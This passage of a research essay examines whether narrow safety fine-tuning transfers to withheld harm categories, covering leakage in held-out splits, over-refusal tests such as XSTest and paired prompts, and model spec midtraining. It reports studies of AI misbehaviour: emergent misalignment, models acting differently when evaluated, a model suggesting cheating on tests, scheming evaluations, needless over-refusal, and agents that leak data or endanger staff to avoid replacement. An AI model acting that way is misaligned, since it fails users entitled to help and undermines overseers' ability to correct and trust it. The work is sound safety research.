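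The best-known evidence for such a shift in character is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described again in *Nature* in 2026. The models they trained to write insecure code also expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the code teaches these wishes. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a person who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. Writing such code on request is no evidence of malice, which would explain why presenting it as course material prevented most of the broader misbehaviour. The same process, with good examples, could explain the emergent alignment that Del Pinal and colleagues reported.

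Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then also answered that the United States had 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. This result is hard to explain by a concept of harm. The training seems to have moved the Assistant character to that period. A narrow set of harmless examples can therefore affect unrelated answers through associations the model already had.

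Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that make emergent misalignment possible, using three kinds of training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. For each kind, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer another 1,000 prompts. They used these answers to find the weights, then removed them from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. The new model still learned the narrow behaviour but misbehaved much less on other subjects. Removing weights found with one kind of data often also reduced the broader misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on another kind.

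Whatever let the behaviour spread must therefore have existed before the harmful fine-tuning, and could have come from pretraining or from the models' original safety training. Removing the weights for answering harmful requests did not prevent emergent misalignment, which suggests that answering such requests and emergent misalignment depend on different parts of the network. That weakens the case for using emergent misalignment as a guide to what happens in a held-out category test, which measures whether the model helps with a harmful request.

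### What each account predicts for a withheld category

Fine-tuning could draw on a concept of harm, a general refusal response or a character. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* builds on earlier work that found a single direction that controls refusal and distinguished it from the model's representations of harm. Training on one category might simply make that refusal response easier to trigger. All three accounts predict some transfer, but differ on where it should stop and what else training should change.

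| What fine-tuning draws on | Declines a withheld request when | Likely side effects | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept of harm | The source model could recognise the harm | Few changes outside harmful requests | Many failures on requests whose harm the source model recognises |
| Shared refusal response | The request triggers refusal for any reason | More refusals of harmless requests | Better behaviour on tasks where refusing does not help |
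| Character | That character would object | Changes in honesty, advice and opinions | The same transfer whatever character the example answers suggest |

Existing results somewhat support the character account. Del Pinal and colleagues' four harassment-trained models differed widely in how often they helped with misinformation, depending on the ethical code behind their example answers. A concept of harm that came entirely from pretraining would not obviously produce such a spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues' health-trained model cheated less on coding tasks, which a greater tendency to refuse cannot easily explain.

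The accounts are also compatible. Even if training has selected a conscientious character, the model still has to recognise harm and turn its objection into a refusal. If it failed at either step on the withheld category, it would refuse less often there than on the categories it was trained on.

### Does the origin matter?

A developer could reasonably reply that it does not matter where the behaviour came from. If a model fine-tuned on harassment examples reliably declines to write propaganda, its users are equally safe whether it learned the reason from those 500 examples or from pretraining. People also learn new rules using ideas they already have, as when a nurse who understands privacy learns a hospital's confidentiality policy.

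The reply is convincing for categories that developers have tested, provided they keep the same source model. For untested categories, knowing where the transfer comes from helps to predict what will happen. If transfer depends on pretraining, it should be weakest in cases where human writing offers little guidance, such as a new type of crime or a company's own rule about what its assistant may discuss. That might be why training Pham and colleagues' classifier on one set of policies improved it so little on others, though their evidence on this point is limited.

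Where a behaviour comes from may also affect how long it lasts. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the unpruned Llama model on an ordinary instruction dataset, its average harmfulness on plain requests rose from about 0.03 to 0.30 on a 0-to-1 scale. If safety training mainly links a response to existing knowledge, later training could weaken that link and leave the knowledge intact. But a newly taught rule might be just as easy to lose, so only a direct comparison could show whether elicited behaviour is less durable.

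### Telling teaching from elicitation

If fine-tuning elicits what pretraining taught, it should need very little data. A researcher could train narrow models on 5, 50 and 500 harassment examples and compare their transfer ratios. If five examples gave nearly as high a ratio as 500, the model probably did not learn its concept of harm from them.

A more precise version of this test uses information theory to measure how surprising each training answer is to the model just before it trains on that answer. If half the prompts require refusal and the model can only guess, each answer carries one bit of information. A model that guesses for 300 examples before it finds the rule has needed about 300 bits, while a model that finds it after five has needed about five. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formalises the distinction between teaching and elicitation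 with definitions, proofs and toy models.

A small number of bits would not be enough to prove elicitation, because some shortcuts are also easy to learn. A model might need only a few examples to learn the rule "decline anything about co-workers". Researchers would also have to test the model on the withheld category, where that shortcut fails but an elicited concept of harm should still work.

A stronger test would teach a rule that the model could not have seen in pretraining. Marks and colleagues describe two experiments that come close. In one, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In the other, they trained a model on documents claiming that it adds type hints (notes about the kind of data a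 program uses) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

The second rule is arbitrary, and a human character would be unlikely to follow it, so the model must have learned the connection from the new documents. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a new rule as well as elicit one the model already knows. But the rule was stated outright in both experiments, so neither tested whether a model could infer a rule from examples in some categories and apply it to another.

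An experiment could test this with an invented prohibition, such as never helping anyone to complete a set. The training data would show the assistant declining to name the last stamp in a series, the missing song on an album or the final dish in a traditional menu, without explaining why. Travel requests would be withheld from training. A model that had learned the rule would decline to name the one South American country a user had yet to visit, but would still recommend sights in Peru. The training data would also need to show the assistant answering harmless requests about stamps, music and food, or the model might learn to avoid those subjects instead.

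The researcher would then run an ordinary held-out test on harm with the same source model. Each experiment would use enough examples for the two fine-tuned models to perform equally well on new prompts from their trained categories. If the transfer ratio were 0.80 for harm and 0.15 for the invented rule, most of the transfer on harm would probably depend on what the model already knew. If both ratios were 0.80, the model could evidently extend a new rule from fine-tuning examples alone, and the case for crediting the safety data would be much stronger.

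Researchers could also test this by keeping the safety training fixed and varying the amount of pretraining. They could take saved versions of OLMo 3 from early, middle and late pretraining, teach each to follow instructions, and then give them all the same narrow safety training. If all of them learned to decline new harassment requests but only the later ones declined misinformation, the additional pretraining would explain the difference. The early models might also be generally unable to understand the requests, so the researchers would need to check that separately.

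Even an invented rule would draw on concepts the model learned in pretraining. The prohibition on completing sets uses the ordinary idea of a set, and fine-tuning would add only the link between that idea and refusal. Success would show that safety data can teach a new reason for refusing, but not that it can teach the concepts needed to apply that reason.

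## Was the category really absent from training?

All three views assume that safety training contained nothing from the withheld category. If it did, a high transfer ratio may only mean that the model learned the category from its training data. *Leakage* is any route by which information about the withheld category reaches the model during training. Information can leak through the prompts, the example answers, the model that researchers start from, or any model they use to write the answers.

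### Screening the prompts

The most obvious way for a held-out category to remain in training is through prompts that belong to two categories. A request for help slipping a drug into a rival's drink is harassment, but it also involves chemical harm. If the dataset lists it only as harassment, it will stay in training when a researcher withholds the chemical and biological harm category.

Del Pinal and colleagues had two language models, Claude and Gemini, independently check 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content. The researchers removed the two flagged prompts and chose 500 of the rest for training. The two models also looked for misinformation in 700 candidate prompts about illegal acts and flagged none. The researchers conclude that the screen "guarantees" that the harassment-trained models never saw any chemical or biological content.

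Random errors by the judges are a minor concern. If the judges missed half of the overlapping harassment prompts, only one or two would have ended up among the 500. If the pool of illegal acts had contained ten prompts about misinformation and the judges had an even chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all ten would have been about one in a thousand.

It is more worrying if both judges miss the same prompts. Requests about illegal acts usually include some about scams or forged documents, which involve deceiving people. If the judges found no misinformation among the 700, they may have counted only false claims aimed at the public, such as propaganda. That definition is reasonable, but a model could still have learned from prompts about scams not to help people deceive others.

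The other withheld category is also unclearly defined. Del Pinal and colleagues describe it as "weapons" in their main text and as chemical or biological content in an appendix. A judge looking for weapons would probably not flag the request about the spiked drink, although the test category is broad enough to include buying party drugs. Researchers could measure how often judges miss such prompts by adding 50 with a known overlap to the pool and counting how many the judges catch.

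The reported screen covers only the harmful prompts, which make up half of each model's training examples. The ordinary helpful examples could include chemistry questions, though these would be more likely to encourage answers than refusals. Del Pinal and colleagues also do not report checking the chemical and biological test prompts for harassment. Orgad and colleagues cleaned both the test set and the data they used to choose which weights to prune.

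### The same harm under another label

Overlap between categories can be common. *BeaverTails* (2023) introduces a dataset of prompts and answers labelled with 14 kinds of harm and states that the categories "are not exclusive". Its labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408. If each label applied to 10% of cases, that correlation would mean about 47% of the cases with one label also had the other.

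A researcher who looks at only one label per prompt would miss examples of the withheld category that remain in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes each BeaverTails prompt as having one primary category that may overlap with others. If a researcher withheld every prompt whose primary label is hate speech, prompts with discrimination as the primary label and hate speech as a secondary one would stay in training. The paper avoids this problem by merging the two categories into a single test set.

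Prompts can also reappear in different words. *Learning to Stay Safe* removes near-duplicate prompts by comparing their text, then checks by hand that no remaining prompt trivially paraphrases one in its safety tests. Text matching would connect a request to ruin a co-worker's reputation with one to ruin a colleague's, but it could easily miss a request for a story that would make the office stop trusting Dana, which a dataset might label as misinformation.

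Datasets with different names may also share prompts. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) used BeaverTails for harmful fine-tuning and safety tests. To avoid contamination, it trained its reference models on a separate dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. But *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that PKU-SafeRLHF includes prompts from BeaverTails, so using a separate dataset may not have fully prevented contamination.

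Overlap with the training data can make transfer look easier than it is. In the invented experiment, the source model gave harmful answers to 80% of requests in the withheld category B, the narrow model to 25% and the broad model to 10%, for a transfer ratio of 0.79. Suppose half of the requests in B are for false rumours about a named person, which resemble the harassment prompts in training. If the narrow model gives harmful answers to 10% of these and 40% of the rest, its average is still 25%. If the source and broad models' rates are the same for both halves, the transfer ratio for the requests that do not resemble the training data is only (80 − 40)/(80 − 10), or 0.57.

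A very broad training category can also include material from the held-out category. Del Pinal and colleagues did not report screening their illegal-act prompts for chemical or biological content, so requests about drugs or explosives may have remained. This overlap could partly explain why the models trained on illegal acts gave harmful answers to only 4.8% to 14.3% of chemical and biological requests, a far smaller share than the harassment-trained models did. Screening the illegal-act prompts for this content and retraining the models would show how much the overlap contributed.

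One remedy is to group related data and withhold the whole group. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a detector that examines saved versions of a model for signs that fine-tuning has made it dangerous. The paper put bad medical advice, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation into one category and withheld all three. If it had withheld only the medical advice, the detector could have learned from the other two, which are closely related to it.

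The detector still missed only 7.6% of the dangerous versions, although the rate varied from 1.0% for Mistral to 31.7% for Qwen. Without the advice data, the detector for Qwen had only eight dangerous versions to learn from, compared with 98 for Mistral, so a shortage of examples may explain the failures better than the missing category. Even this grouping is debatable, because data on extreme sports stayed in training, and encouraging people to take reckless risks is arguably bad advice too.

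### Withholding a whole list of policies

In *PolicyMem*, Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) withheld entire taxonomies, or lists of harm categories, instead of single categories. Their system includes a classifier that judges whether a model's answer is safe, and they trained it on five public datasets with 77 policies in total. For the held-out test, they trained a new version on four of the datasets, without the fifth one's policies, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each dataset.

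AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen unsafe answer higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The average AUROC was 0.958 when all five datasets were in training and 0.930 when the tested one was withheld. The fall is small, but the share of pairs in which the safe answer scored higher rose by two-thirds, from 4.2% to 7.0%.

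This test removes a list of policies from training, but examples of the harms on that list may remain. Two of the five datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, cover similar material and may share prompts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that its prompts keep the basic characteristics of BeaverTails, with a more varied distribution. Based on the published training set sizes, PKU-SafeRLHF would supply about 68% of the training examples when BeaverTails is withheld.

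A theorem in the paper shows why such overlap matters. The classifier gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for every policy, and the answer's overall score, *κ*, is the highest of these. Suppose an answer would have scored *e* on a policy that is missing from training. Bei and colleagues prove that

*κ* ≥ *e* − *δ*

where *δ* measures how far the missing policy is from the closest remaining one. It is the largest possible difference between the scores that these two policies could give the same answer. If *e* is 0.9 and *δ* is 0.2, the overall score must be at least 0.7. If no remaining policy is similar, *δ* may be close to 1, and the formula guarantees almost nothing.

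The theorem therefore guarantees transfer only when a similar policy remains in training. The classifier might also do well on unrelated policies, but this test cannot show that. A stricter version would withhold one harm from all five datasets. For privacy, the researcher would remove every case that involves privacy from the training data, whatever its label, and test the classifier on those cases. Many cases have several labels (unsafe cases in BeaverTails average 1.68), so the researcher would need to check every label.

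### Answers that state the rule

Even a perfect screen of the prompts would not check the answers. Del Pinal and colleagues did not train their models on the constitutions themselves, but the model that wrote the answers had to follow them, so the constitutions' general rules could reappear in the answers. For example, the deontological constitution strictly forbids murder, torture, coercion and intentional harm to innocents. The answer written under it about the co-worker's reputation says that intentionally harming an innocent co-worker would violate "categorical moral prohibitions". Training on hundreds of answers like this could teach a model a general rule against intentionally harming innocent people, which would cover poisoning as well as gossip.

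An answer could also name the withheld harm directly. The writing model's criticisms of the source model's reply about the co-worker mentioned misinformation under both the virtue constitution ("aids in spreading misinformation") and the subordinate constitution. The criticisms were not part of the training data, and the final answers to that prompt did not use the word. However, answers about fraud or forgery could easily include similar warnings, and the strict test for the models trained on illegal acts was on misinformation. Del Pinal and colleagues do not report screening the answers.

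The virtue constitution's article on truth is unlikely to explain most of the virtue model's improvement on misinformation, because the deontological model, which had no such article, did almost as well in the strict test.

Whether a general rule in the answers counts as leakage depends on what the researcher claims. The reasons are part of the method if the claim is that training on reasoned refusals of harassment makes a model safer elsewhere. But if the researcher claims that the model worked out a principle from examples, answers that state the principle are a serious problem. A researcher could test the effect of the stated rule by training a second model on the same answers with the general statements removed. For example, an answer would still warn that a rumour would damage the co-worker's career, but would no longer say that harming innocent people is always wrong. If the transfer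 ratio barely changed, the stated rule was probably not responsible for the transfer.

Bei and colleagues' classifier learns from policy text more directly, turning written descriptions of policies into the representations it uses for scoring. When they added the descriptions from one dataset, Aegis 2.0, without any labelled examples from it, the classifier's detection of unsafe answers reached 92% of the level it achieved with joint training. It was much worse at identifying which policy an answer broke, but 50 examples per policy raised this to 93% of the jointly trained level. The descriptions may not fully explain the detection result, since the classifier also separated safe from unsafe answers well when a taxonomy's policies were missing. Still, a study has not withheld a category if it trains on a description of the harm, even if it leaves out all examples.

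The model that writes the answers, often called the teacher, can also pass on its own safety training. A teacher that has learned to refuse in every category might write that it cannot help with "anything illegal, dangerous or misleading" even when the request is about harassment. Del Pinal and colleagues reduced this risk by using Hermes 3, which had only light safety training. Comparing the narrow and broad models would not remove the effect, because a phrase that mentions the withheld harm gives the narrow model information it should not have. Researchers can screen the answers for such phrases in the same way as they screen the prompts.

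### Source models with earlier safety training

The source model may also have learned about the withheld category from earlier safety training. Del Pinal and colleagues' helpful-only source model shows little sign of this, since it usually helped with requests in both withheld categories.

A model that its developer describes as pretrained may still have had safety training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues found that pretrained Qwen models already refused some harmful requests, which suggests they had received some safety training. The paper describes Mistral-7B-Instruct as lacking explicit safety training, which is reassuring about Del Pinal and colleagues' choice of Mistral 7B.

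A set of ordinary instructions can contain safety material. Orgad and colleagues filtered safety-related prompts out of Alpaca before using it as an example of harmless data. Del Pinal and colleagues used Alpaca to make their source model and may have left such prompts in. The model's high harmful-response rate suggests that any such prompts had little effect.

A high rate is less reassuring if the source model had full safety training and someone later removed its refusals. Such a model might answer every request but keep much of what it had learned about when to refuse. A few hundred harassment examples could then restore its old refusals in every category, and the result would look like transfer from harassment. Kumar and colleagues used models like this, which were reasonable for comparing two training methods but would be a poor starting point for a held-out test. Bei and colleagues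 built their classifier on instruction-tuned Qwen models, whose earlier training may have covered some of the same harms.

### Testing a released commercial model

Outsiders cannot run a clean held-out test on a commercial model whose safety data are unpublished, because they cannot confirm that any category was missing from training. Companies may publish only broad summaries, such as the four headings OpenAI uses "for presentation purposes" in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. A reader cannot tell from the share of "illicit" prompts whether those prompts included forged prescriptions or fake charities.

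Even with a complete list of training prompts, researchers would need the model as it was before safety training, so that they could train a narrow version without the category. If they fine-tuned the released model on harassment instead, any refusals in other categories could come from the company's own training.

Testing the model on a type of harm that first appeared after its release, such as a new scam, may not solve this problem. The training data could not have mentioned the scam, but the safety training probably covered fraud, so success might show only that the model had learned a rule for fraud. The developer is in a much better position to run a proper held-out test, but outsiders can judge that test only by what the developer discloses.

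### What a study should disclose

The number of prompts that a screen removed is not enough to judge a split. Two removals could mean that the categories hardly overlap or that the judges used a narrow definition. Readers need to see the materials behind the split:

| What to publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Category definitions and instructions to the judges | Whether the screen covered everything in the test category |
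| The judges' results on planted or hand-labelled prompts | How much overlap the screen missed |
| All training prompts and answers, including ordinary helpful ones | Whether the withheld harm appears under another label or as part of a general rule |
| Constitutions, policies and the name of the teacher | How the withheld harm could have entered the answers |
| The source model's training history and its harmful-response rate in each category | Whether the model had already learned to refuse |
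| All test prompts and their labels | Whether any belong to a trained category or repeat training prompts |

Del Pinal and colleagues disclose much of this, including the constitutions, the source model's rates, their test prompts and the scripts for generating training data. They do not say whether a flag from one judge was enough to remove a prompt. They did not release the trained models or the answers from their tests, though other researchers can recreate these with the scripts. If the teacher generated the training answers again, the wording might differ, so the originals would be the best evidence of whether any training answer mentioned the withheld harms.

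Publishing detailed results also helps readers resolve inconsistencies. Del Pinal and colleagues refer to 100 test prompts per category when describing their judge, but their results table lists 42 for chemical and biological harm. The table's figure must be right, because the reported rate of 44.3% corresponds to 93 harmful answers out of 210, with five answers to each of 42 prompts. No whole number of harmful answers out of 500 would give that rate.

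Some training and test prompts may be too dangerous to publish, particularly those about weapons. A developer could let independent researchers inspect them privately and publish the researchers' count of overlapping prompts. The same arrangement would work for a company that wants to keep its safety data secret.

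## Is the model refusing everything, or applying a principle?

A useless model can score well even on a split with no leakage. In the invented experiment, the source model gave harmful answers to 80% of requests in the withheld category B, and the broad model to 10%. Suppose we replace the narrow model with one that refuses every request. Its harmful-response rate is zero on both A and B, so its held-out gap is also zero. Its corrected gap is 0 − 4 = −4 points, and its transfer ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14. By these figures, it learned more about B than the broad model, which trained on B. All three measures count only harmful answers, so refusing harmless requests does not affect them.

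A model that refuses everything on certain subjects, such as poisons or elections, is harder to spot than one that refuses everything. The models that Del Pinal and colleagues trained on harassment didn't refuse everything, since they still gave harmful answers to many chemical and biological requests. But the study did not test harmless requests on the same subjects, so the models may also have refused many of those.

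One published answer is mildly reassuring. When asked where to buy party drugs, the virtue model trained on harassment declined to help with the purchase but offered factual information about the drugs and their risks. A model that avoided the whole subject would not have made that offer, but one answer can't show how often the model responded this way.

### Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one

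The remedy is to pair each harmful prompt in the withheld category with a harmless one on the same subject and in similar words. For example, a request for a news story falsely claiming that an election was rigged could be paired with a request for one about how such a claim was disproved. The researcher then measures how often the model refuses both kinds of prompt. Ordinary conversations are not a good substitute for the harmless prompts, because a model that refuses anything about elections will still help with recipes.

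Suppose a researcher tests four models on 100 pairs from category B, and every harmful request that a model doesn't refuse gets a harmful answer:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless partners refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| Narrow model X | 75% | 8% | 67 |
| Narrow model Y | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

X and Y both have a harmful-response rate of 25% on B, so they have the same transfer ratio. But X has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while Y has mostly learned to refuse requests about B. Y separates the two kinds of request slightly less well than the source model did before any safety training, as measured by the difference in the last column.

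*RefusalBench* (2026) uses the same difference, *J*, to score models on biology research prompts. *J* is a model's refusal rate on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful research, minus its refusal rate on benign ones. It runs from −1 to +1. *RefusalBench* argues that refusal rates alone rank models incorrectly. Counting every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct is debatable, since many people who ask such questions have good reasons, so the harmful half of each pair in a held-out test should be clearly harmful.

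*J* also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, though a developer may care far more about one of them. Publishing both rates is safer, as *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does for a held-out set of pairs with 1,539 prompts on each side. Its scoring program has a small flaw that others could easily repeat. When it can't read the judge's output, it counts the answer as not a refusal, which makes a model look better on the harmless side and worse on the harmful side.

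Pairs also let a researcher count how often a model gets both halves right. X must get both right on at least 67 of the 100 pairs, because it makes only 33 mistakes in all. Y can get both right on at most 40, because it answers only 40 of the harmless partners.

The trained categories need pairs too. If X refuses 8% of harmless partners in A but 30% in B, its tendency to refuse has carried over to B better than its ability to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Testing the broad model on the same pairs would show how much of that ability comes from training on examples from B.

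### XSTest and its current use

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of over-refusal. At the time, some chat models refused plainly innocent requests. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 replied that it could not provide information on obtaining illegal substances. *XSTest* has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types, including figures of speech ("kill time"), violence in video games and private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person.

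People labelled all the answers by hand. Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without those instructions, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. A version of Mistral 7B refused or partly refused only four of the 250 safe prompts, but it helped with even the most unsafe prompts. GPT-4 had the best balance, refusing all but one of the unsafe prompts and fully refusing 6.4% of the safe ones, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

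Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", or too much sensitivity to particular words. Misra and colleagues found the same weakness when they changed one word in a request for television series. This weakness would have raised a model's score on a held-out test that contains only harmful prompts.

Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still routinely run XSTest after safety fine-tuning. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B that helped with almost none of the harmful requests in another benchmark. A model that refused everything would get the same result, so the paper also tested the model on XSTest, where it refused 3.6% of the safe prompts, fewer than before the fine-tuning. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give one fixed refusal message still did not refuse indiscriminately, rejecting 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2%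 of the safe ones.

XSTest is less useful for telling good models apart. A rate of 3.6% is nine prompts out of 250, so one model can beat another by only two or three prompts. The prompts are single English sentences that have been public for three years, and newer models may have trained on them or on imitations. They are also grouped by how they resemble unsafe requests, with no set for each category of harm. A model could pass XSTest and still refuse most harmless questions about toxicology, so a held-out test needs its own pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

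### How often OpenAI's model refused

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether refusals could explain the gains of the beneficial-behaviour model they trained on conversations from all twelve domains. They used another model to classify answers from the beneficial-behaviour model and the compute-matched baseline as refusals, partial refusals or non-refusals.

On the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% for the baseline to 23.9% for the beneficial-behaviour model. In everyday chat it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The model was not refusing indiscriminately, since it still answered more than 97% of ordinary conversations. It also did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction following, and on one programming benchmark it solved 30.5% of the tasks against the baseline's 23.4%. It would probably have scored lower on these tests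 if it had started refusing harmless work.

But the check does not rule out over-refusal on sensitive subjects. The refusal rate in everyday conversations nearly doubled, adding about 12 refusals per thousand, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the model has become somewhat more conservative. The largest increase was on an evaluation of emotional reliance, where refusals went from 7% to 40%. Some of these refusals may have been appropriate. To find out, the researchers would need to test harmless versions of those prompts, such as a lonely user's request for help planning a dinner with friends.

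### Comparing only the answers

Jagadeesh and colleagues also removed refusals from the comparison. In each of 20 evaluations, they kept only the prompts that both models had answered. The beneficial-behaviour model scored higher on 19 of the 20, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 14 of the gains were statistically significant.

One of the paper's examples shows what such a gain can look like. A user wants to improve a classifier for abusive comments and mentions that the automatic tests require only a high score. Neither model refuses. The baseline suggests cheating the tests by rewriting the code to return a fixed score without training anything, while the beneficial-behaviour model suggests ways to train a better classifier.

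The figure of 19 out of 20 overstates how far the gains spread, because seven of the evaluations measure the same traits that the training rewarded. The average gain on those seven was 0.199, against 0.061 on the other 13. Here are some of the results on prompts that both models answered:

| Evaluation | Baseline refusals | Beneficial-behaviour refusals | Gain on answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
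| Truthfulness (a trained trait) | 2.1% | 3.2% | +0.167 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Avoiding deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| General misalignment | 13.7% | 17.1% | +0.023 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

The coding result is the strongest, because the model improved greatly while refusing less often. The paper also reports an overall improvement on anti-scheming, which tests for covert pursuit of unauthorised goals. That improvement almost disappeared once refusals were removed, so much of it may have come from refusing.

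Removing refused prompts from the comparison can also make a model seem to give better answers when it has only learned when to refuse. Suppose two models would each answer badly on 30 of 100 prompts, with no connection between which prompts they get wrong. One then learns to refuse 10 of its 30 bad cases and otherwise stays the same. On the remaining 90 prompts, it answers badly on 20, or 22%, while the other model still answers badly on about 30%.

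This effect could explain some of the smaller gains, such as the one on medical questions, where refusals rose by almost eight points. It can't explain the coding result or most of the gains on trained traits, where refusals rose by only one to four points. Refusal is therefore a poor explanation for the overall improvement, though a plausible one for the gains on several individual tests.

The main limitation of these checks for a held-out split is that they used the model trained on all twelve domains. A claim about transfer depends most on the refusals of the health-only model and the model trained without health or science, which are much closer to narrow models.

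### The same conversations with a different reward

The gains might also have come from practising on realistic, difficult conversations, whatever the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the original reward, for beneficial behaviour, produced significant improvements on seven.

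This comparison rules out the simplest version of the data explanation, that exposure to the subject matter is enough. The outcome depended on what the reward favoured, much as it depended on the stated purpose of insecure code in the work on emergent misalignment. The comparison is less useful as a check on over-refusal, because a reward for helpfulness probably discourages refusing. The two models may therefore differ in their readiness to refuse as well as in their honesty or care.

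Another possibility is that the model learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts based on real use of OpenAI's products, which look less like tests. The beneficial-behaviour model did better than the baseline on 14 of these. Its average advantage was 3.6 points across the 16, compared with 9.1 points across all 53. Recognising tests may have contributed to the larger figure, or the realistic evaluations may have had less room for improvement.

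### Many principles recommend the same refusals

Suppose a narrow model passes all these checks. It refuses harmful requests in the withheld category, helps with their harmless counterparts and gives better answers when it helps. We could then say that it has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but several principles might still explain its behaviour.

A model might decline to suggest ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation because spreading rumours would hurt someone, because it breaks workplace rules, or because a manager would disapprove. All three reasons also count against helping someone steal a colleague's password, so holding out the cybercrime category would not show which one the model had learned. The reasons lead to different responses when a nurse asks for help telling a newspaper that her hospital is hiding avoidable deaths, although her contract forbids it. A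 model concerned with harm might help her, while one that follows rules or defers to managers would decline.

Most safety benchmarks leave out cases like the nurse's because people disagree about the right answer. Del Pinal and colleagues make this point about HarmBench, where declining nearly every request is right under any reasonable ethical theory. They accept that their results on harmful requests are compatible with a model that has become a generic good assistant with no particular ethical outlook.

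### Cheese preferences and two different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how far two models can diverge after identical fine-tuning. The researchers added a training stage between pretraining and the ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model reads many synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, which is a developer's description of how the model should behave and why.

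In the simplest version, the example conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, favour American things, or just like those cheeses. The conversations alone don't determine which of these the model should learn.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The affordability copy favoured cheaper items in areas the cheese data did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The America copy gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

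Both models were fine-tuned on the same data, so it's impossible to tell from the data which principle each one learned. If the researchers had tested only products that were both cheap and American, the two models could have scored the same, and nobody would have noticed that they held different values.

The documents stated each value outright, so the models did not have to infer it from the cheese conversations. But models trained on the documents with only general instruction training, and no cheese conversations, generalised less. One plausible reading is that the documents supplied the value and the conversations trained the models to act on it. In a similar example from Marks and colleagues, an assistant learned to answer in German from documents saying that it does, without needing examples of the behaviour.

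### Teaching a model why it should accept replacement

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In their tests, the model handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger.

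Each conversation in the fine-tuning data had only a single question and answer. The spec explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

The researchers compared their method with a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its written guidelines before it answers. The baseline used fine-tuning conversations that included such reasoning, but none of the extra documents. These are the rates of harmful action:

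| Model | Starting rate | Deliberative-alignment baseline | Documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. The combination's advantage over the baseline was very large for Qwen2.5 and modest for Qwen3. When the researchers increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 examples to 80,000, the Qwen3 baseline caught up, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. They ran that comparison with only one seed, and say harder tests are needed to tell the methods apart at that scale.

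With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result, and Qwen3 needed between 10 and 60 times fewer, depending on whether the examples included written reasoning. But the documents came to 41 million tokens, so the total reduction in training was smaller than these figures suggest.

An agent could also refuse everything. If it ignored its email, it would never leak a document or endanger anyone, and its rate of harmful action would be zero. A harmless partner for this test would give the agent the same inbox and an ordinary task to finish, sometimes one that involves confidential files or the plan to replace the model. An agent with a sound principle should do that work and still accept being replaced.

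### Bare rules, more rules, or reasons

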